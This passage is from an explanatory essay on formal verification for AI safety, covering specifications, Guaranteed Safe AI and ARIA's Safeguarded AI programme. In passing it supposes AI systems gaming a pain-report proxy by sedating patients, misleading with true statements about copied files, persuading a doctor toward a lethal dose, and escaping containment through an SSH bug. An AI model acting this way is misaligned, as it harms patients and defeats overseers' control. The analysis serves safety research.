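The Lean project runs a public comparison that tests proof checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, including two versions of the official kernel. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof, and the other 27, including both official versions, accepted none. The tests can only include tricks that somebody has already thought of, so a checker that passes them all could still accept an invalid proof that uses a new one.

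Another defence is to verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a checker written in Lean and a proof that parts of it are correct. The work has exposed one soundness bug. But a program has to check that proof too, so some program must always be trusted.

A false proof can also look valid even when the kernel doesn't accept it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows an editor displaying blue check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that splits text.

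### What the other remedies leave over

A verified compiler removes one large program from the trusted base. It still depends on formal descriptions of the programming language and the processor, as the PowerPC bug showed, and it is guaranteed to preserve only the properties its proof covers. Cryptographers, for instance, write code whose running time does not depend on the secret key, so that an attacker cannot learn the key by timing the code. Bhargavan acknowledges that compilers can undo this protection, and that Cryspen does not prove the compiled program still has it. A proof about the compiled code could show that it does, but would need a description of the processor's timing.

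Extending proofs to more of the program also helps. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems and no bugs in its connecting code. Where a full proof would take too much work, a simple analyser can check some of the unverified code. An analyser that tracks the range of each number could flag both the overflow in Lean's runtime and the message counter error in Cryspen's library.

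Testing works well on the unverified code around a verified program, because that code is often short. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates network packets, interrupts disk writes and deliberately makes the verifier fail. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. The three it misses include the crash caused by running out of stack memory.

The same toolkit can test a specification by making random changes to the program. If a change disables something useful and the program still passes verification, the specification did not require that behavior. In IronFleet, finding such a change took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function. The method works only when the program already does the right thing, so it cannot reveal a requirement that both the program and its specification lack.

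### How much this weakens the first premise

The case for code began with the premise that tools can establish properties for every input. That premise holds up well if the trusted base is correct and the guarantee is limited to the properties someone stated. In the studies of compilers and distributed systems, people who tried hard to break the verified parts found almost no errors in what those parts computed.

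A bug in code without a proof could be on any line, but an auditor of lean-zip, which has a proof, can start with the archive parser, the runtime and the wording of the theorem. Fonseca and colleagues found that the components with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, although they did not search the operating system or the hardware, which are also part of the trusted base and much larger. Attackers can start with the same components, so someone has to find and fix the bugs there before they do.

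The list also has to be accurate, and Cryspen's was not. Software can generate much of the list, which matters if AI systems write more code than people can review. A tool can report which functions have no theorem, which proofs the build skipped and which axioms a result depends on, but it cannot list requirements that nobody thought to write down.

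## Can the safety properties that matter be written as specifications?

A proof establishes only what its specification requires, so the safety case for code depends on what people can specify. "The program never writes outside its own memory" is easy to state formally, but researchers have no generally accepted formal version of "the program never deceives anyone." Most of the properties people want from a safe AI system fall between these two in difficulty, and the harder ones involve more of the world outside the program.

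### Eight properties, from easiest to hardest to state

| Property | What the specification mentions | Does it involve the world? | Can tools check it in code? | Can tools check it in a network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reads, writes and releases of memory | No | Yes, even in large programs | Yes, one proof about the inference code covers any weights |
| Termination | The end of a run | No | Often | Yes, each pass has a fixed length |
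| Resource limits | Numbers of steps or bytes | Only if the limit is in seconds | Sometimes | Yes, for each pass |
| Information flow | Pairs of runs with different secrets | Only if an observer can measure time or power use | Often | Only in small networks |
| Authorization | The order of approvals and actions | Only to link a signature to a person | Yes, in a small program that controls the action | No, so code around the network has to enforce it |
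| Physical bound | Sensor readings, commands and physics | Yes, a limited part | Yes, if the physics is simple | Only in small controllers |
| No deception | Statements, beliefs and listeners | Yes, including minds | No accepted specification | No accepted specification |
| No serious harm | Outcomes, alternatives and values | Yes, possibly all of it | Only relative to a model of the world | Only relative to a model, and for small networks |

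For the first three properties, networks do at least as well as code. A feed-forward network has no loops, so engineers know in advance how long each pass takes. A large synthesized program may contain thousands of loops, and each needs its own argument that it terminates. A language model could keep producing text indefinitely, but a line of ordinary code can stop it after a set number of tokens.

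Code has its clearest advantage in the middle of the table, where the specification refers to particular data or events inside the system.

### Secret inputs and public outputs

Suppose a hospital program stores patients' diagnoses and publishes the number of free beds. The hospital wants to be sure nobody can learn anything about a diagnosis from the published figure. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the standard definition of this property, noninterference, in 1982. It requires that two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are.

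This definition compares two runs, so watching one run can never reveal a violation. Researchers call such properties hyperproperties.

A type checker can enforce noninterference by labelling each variable as secret or public and rejecting any line that copies a secret into a public variable. It also has to watch for leaks like this one:

```
if diagnosis == "flu": beds = 1
else:                  beds = 0
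```

No line copies the diagnosis, but anyone who sees `beds` learns whether the patient has flu. The checker therefore also forbids changes to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. As usual, it rejects some harmless code. If a patient's age is secret, the checker treats `age - age` as secret too, although the result is always 0.

A more exact method joins two copies of the program, gives them the same public inputs and different secrets, and uses an ordinary verifier to prove that their public outputs never differ. This takes more computation because the verifier has to handle twice as many variables.

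Labels are useless for a fully connected network, because after one layer the checker would label every value secret. The two-copy method still works in principle, but in practice only on networks small enough for a network verifier to handle. Engineers can avoid the problem by never giving the network the secret, but a language model that answers doctors' questions about patients has to see the patients' records.

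Strict noninterference is also too strong for many programs. A login program has to reveal whether a guess is correct, which depends on the secret password. The specification must then list what the program may reveal, and someone has to decide what belongs on the list.

### A rule about permitted actions, written out in full

Consider a pump that gives painkillers to hospital patients, with an AI model that suggests the doses. The hospital wants the pump to give a dose only if a doctor has approved it, and to use each approval only once. As a specification:

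for every run, every moment t and every dose d: given(d, t) ≤ approved(d, t)

Here d is a particular amount of the drug for a particular patient. The left side counts the commands to deliver d that the program has sent the pump up to time t. The right side counts the valid approvals of d that the program has received by then from doctors on the hospital's list.

This function enforces the rule:

```
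def give(d):
    if approvals[d] > 0:
        approvals[d] = approvals[d] - 1
        start_pump(d)
```

Suppose that nothing else in the program calls `start_pump`, that a second function adds 1 to `approvals[d]` whenever a valid approval arrives, and that only one of the two functions runs at a time. Then, between calls, `approvals[d]` always equals doses approved minus doses given. The `if` keeps it from falling below zero, so doses given can never exceed doses approved.

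The order of the last two lines matters if the program can crash and restart with its stored approvals. A crash between them loses an approval, and the patient misses a dose. If the lines were swapped, the same crash could let the patient receive two doses on one approval.

The proof doesn't depend on how the AI model chooses doses, so the model could be a neural network that nobody understands. But the specification covers only the messages the program receives and the commands it sends, not the patient's body. If the model persuades a doctor to approve a lethal dose, the pump can deliver it without violating the specification.

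### Harm, written out in full

A specification that rules out harm needs to define it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sketches a definition that uses a causal model, a set of equations for working out what happened and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default utility representing what is normal. An action causes harm if its outcome has a utility below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

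Suppose a comfortable patient has utility 1, a patient in pain 0.6 and a patient who stops breathing 0, and the default utility is 0.6. If 4 mg stops a patient's breathing and 2 mg would have relieved the pain, giving 4 mg causes harm. Giving nothing does not, because the patient's utility of 0.6 is not below the default. Whether neglect counts as harm therefore depends on the default. If it were 0.9, on the grounds that hospitals normally relieve pain, giving nothing would cause harm.

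With u(d, s) for the utility of the outcome when a patient in condition s receives dose d, the specification might be:

for every condition s and every dose d that the program may give in s:

P( u(d, s) < default(s), and u(d′, s) > u(d, s) for some other dose d′ ) ≤ 1/1,000,000

An analyser can work out from the code which doses the program may give after which sensor readings. Everything else in the formula comes from outside the program. The patient's condition includes facts that the sensors don't measure, such as undiagnosed liver disease. The utility depends on how the body reacts to the drug, and the comparison with d′ concerns something that never happened. Only a model of the world can supply the probability, and people have to choose the default and the one-in-a-million limit. Dalrymple and colleagues offer their definition as a starting point and say that putting it into a complex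 world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

The hospital could instead require that the pump never deliver more than 5 mg in any hour. That also needs a model, but only of how much fluid the pump moves, which engineers can measure. The limit is a proxy for harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. A hard limit on the dose is fairly robust to this, but an AI system could meet a requirement to keep reported pain low by sedating patients until they stopped reporting anything.

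### Why honesty is hard to specify

One simple definition of an honest system is that it never makes a false claim. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines safety this way and proves that a system people can trust to be safe in this sense cannot match human ability on every task. The proofs resemble Turing's argument about whether programs stop. One example uses a program G that queries the system about whether G ever stops. G stops if the system answers "G never stops" and runs forever otherwise.

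Either answer would be false, so a system that never makes a false claim gives neither, and G therefore runs forever. Anyone who trusts the system can work this out, but the system cannot output that answer.

This limit would do little harm in practice, since the system can decline to answer such puzzles. A bigger problem is that the definition doesn't capture deception. Honest mistakes violate it, and a system can satisfy it while misleading people with true statements. For example, an AI agent that copied confidential files yesterday can truthfully say that it has copied nothing today.

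Another option is to forbid statements that the system believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking this would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a neural network.

Explicit code might help here if the program kept everything it had learned in one table. A specification could then require its answers to match the table, and an information-flow proof could show that what it learns affects its actions only through that table, ruling out a second, hidden set of records. But a synthesizer is unlikely to organise a program this way unless someone requires it, and such a program could still mislead people by choosing which true entries to mention.

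### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It groups several research plans under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Each plan combines three components:

- **A world model** takes the state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states and observations with their probabilities. Where nobody knows the probabilities, it can return a whole set of possible distributions.
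- **A safety specification** gives a number from 0 to 1 for each combination of a world model and a policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses actions. The number might be the probability that nobody comes to harm.
- **A verifier** calculates or bounds that number. The system passes if the result lies in an acceptable range.

For the pump, these would be a model of how patients react to the drug, the harm formula, and a tool that proves the pump stays within the one-in-a-million limit.

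Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The weakest world model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Better ones are causal models that experts have fully audited, or models proved to follow from the laws of physics. The highest grade goes to a specification that needs no world model because it holds in every possible world. The rule about approved doses is one example, since it holds whatever happens to the patient.

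The scale for verifiers runs from ad hoc tests to a proof that people can read. A guarantee needs at least a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked. People don't have to be able to read the proof, which is also true of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

The AI system itself can be an opaque network if the verifier checks each proposed action before the system takes it, as the shields for neural controllers do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an understandable world model may be much easier to build than an understandable policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. In that case, explicit code would be most useful in the world model and the verifier. But chess is a favourable example, because people invented its rules and know them exactly.

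### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can write the safety properties that matter as specifications. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, such as the exact state of a patient's body. Dickson adds that an estimate is no substitute for a guarantee. Learning that a DNA synthesis machine makes a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time is much less interesting than a proof that it never does. Dickson writes that no engineered system has such a guarantee.

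Omohundro replied that physicists understand the fundamental laws well enough for everyday conditions, and that engineers already use precise models to build bridges that last. A critic answered that the design rules for bridges work because designers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still find a way to make it fall. The critic has the stronger argument, because Tegmark and Omohundro want proof as a defence against capable adversaries.

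Engineers have proved some properties of physical systems. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about possible collisions. Their proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice. The proof is useful, but it applies to a simplified model of flight, so it fits Dickson's view better than Omohundro's.

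Dalrymple and colleagues propose including uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, checking during use that the model still fits, and having a backup controller ready if it doesn't.

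People are especially hard to predict, so the model could allow a range of human behaviour, and the proof would have to cover all of it. This is an over-approximation, like the interval that contained 101 in the counting loop, and it can fail in the same way. For example, if the model allows a nurse to connect any drug to the pump, no dose can be proved harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate enough models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a proof of safety has to be right about every action the system might take, while a dangerous system needs to be right about only one plan and can adjust it along the way. The system's knowledge of the world might also be in weights that nobody can audit.

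Their strongest reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps people find bad assumptions, but the remaining ones may still be false.

The problem arises in software as well as with bodies and bridges. A commenter on Dickson's post described a program that sends ordinary queries to a database and happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. Proving that this never happens would require a model that includes every server the program might contact, along with those servers' bugs.

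### The gaps that a proof does not close

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on random inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that some researchers greatly overstate what it can do for AI. The talk points to substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality.

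In the hospital, the property is that no patient comes to harm, the specification is the inequality about approved doses, the implementation is the function `give`, and the reality is what flows into the patient's vein. A proof can show that the function satisfies the inequality, but not that the inequality is strong enough to prevent harm or that the tube is clear.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a network with a few billion weights is far beyond what verification tools can handle, and that proofs that treat a network's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant to the real network. Network verifiers have improved since 2024, but nothing in the 2026 competition results suggests they can prove much about a network of that size. The objection is less damaging to Guaranteed Safe AI, which can check a network's proposed actions without verifying its weights.

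But that check needs a world model, and Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. The example is Tegmark and Omohundro's challenge to build DNA synthesis machines that provably make nothing dangerous to people, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

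Omohundro has since described a much simpler target. The machine would make only sequences that a government body or a safety committee has signed, and its hardware would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. This is the rule about approved doses applied to DNA sequences. The biology is as hard as before, but the committee handles it, so the proof doesn't need to cover it.

Dalrymple and colleagues list other targets of this kind, such as AI chips that work only in a permitted place, stop after a set time or can be switched off remotely. Each target replaces a claim about harm with a claim about what a machine will do, which is much easier to prove. But meeting one target blocks only one route to harm, and an AI system could still cause damage through equipment without these controls.

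Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software too, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI models. Explicit software is unlikely to beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks. Building only tools that answer questions doesn't help much either, because someone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and automatically carrying out the answer.

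### Proofs about the software around an AI system

The formal-methods researcher Quinn Dougherty does not try to prove that an AI system has good values, because he expects that a specification of human values would contain loopholes that a powerful optimiser would find. He also considers the proofs about small transformers by Gross and colleagues close to a negative result, because the same approach would require far too many resources on modern models.

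Dougherty wants to use proofs on the ordinary software around AI systems. Some of this software keeps an AI system contained. For example, plans for controlling untrusted AI often rely on SSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely, and a bug in SSH could defeat those plans. A hostile system might also attack other software, such as the programs that run power grids. Dougherty favours one arrangement in which an AI system can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets the overseers' specification.

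A proof about software gives only one layer of protection. It normally assumes that memory keeps its contents, so it doesn't cover an attack like Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same memory cells over and over until bits in neighbouring cells change. Omohundro would extend the proofs to the electronics, while Dougherty accepts that gaps will remain and relies on other defences as well.

Dougherty's plan is easier to carry out because most of its specifications are only about software. But containing a system doesn't ensure that it uses its permissions well, since the dosing model can stay within its container and still recommend a fatal dose.

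### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has moved towards the narrower targets. ARIA is backing it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI systems. It hoped to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

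Nora Ammann directs the programme and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she gives two reasons for changing the programme: AI had advanced faster than expected, and an international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million into open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models, specifications and proofs.

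The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA funds eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is accepting further proposals and offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Each team must provide machine-checked proofs of its software's main security properties and state what it assumes about attackers. ARIA will have a separate team attack each verified system.

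Ammann cites a good precedent for this, an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

ARIA's reasons for changing the plan concern the pace of AI and the politics around it, so the change doesn't show that world models failed. ARIA still aims to extend the programme's tools to energy grids and medical devices. One form of specification it has in mind would limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For the pump, doing nothing would mean giving no painkiller, so leaving a patient in pain would never count as harm.

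Ammann recognises that such choices matter more as proofs become easier to produce. As AI takes over finding proofs, people's trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how groups who disagree about acceptable risk could agree on a specification.

### Which objections apply equally to code and weights?

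If engineers replaced the AI model in the hospital with a synthesized program that chose doses equally well, Dickson's objection would be just as strong, because the harm formula would still need a model of the patient's body. Hatfield-Dodds's objection would also remain, because someone would still have to show that that model of the body is right. People would still disagree about the default utility, and a program that made only true statements could still mislead a doctor.

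The theoretical limits don't favour code either. Neither a program nor a network could give a true answer about G. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that any attempt to specify correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. The argument applies to both code and weights. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet tools solve many real cases, so NP-completeness alone doesn't settle what is practical.

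Explicit code answers the objection that weights are intractable to analyse, provided the code stays analysable as it grows. It may also make honesty slightly easier to specify, if the program stores its beliefs where a specification can refer to them. But it is open to the objection that it will perform worse than a neural network.

The fifth premise, that the properties tools can prove bear on safety, therefore holds for only part of what people want. A memory error could let an attacker take over the pump, and a missing check could let the pump give a dose that no doctor approved, so proofs that rule these out protect patients. But both proofs concern the software around the neural network, so the hospital can have them even if the network suggests the doses.

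Replacing the network with code would let engineers prove properties of the suggestions themselves, such as that the program never recommends more than a set amount per kilogram of body weight. Tools can already prove such limits for small networks, and they might be able to prove them for much larger systems written as code. Doctors would still have to set that amount and decide which patients need a lower one.
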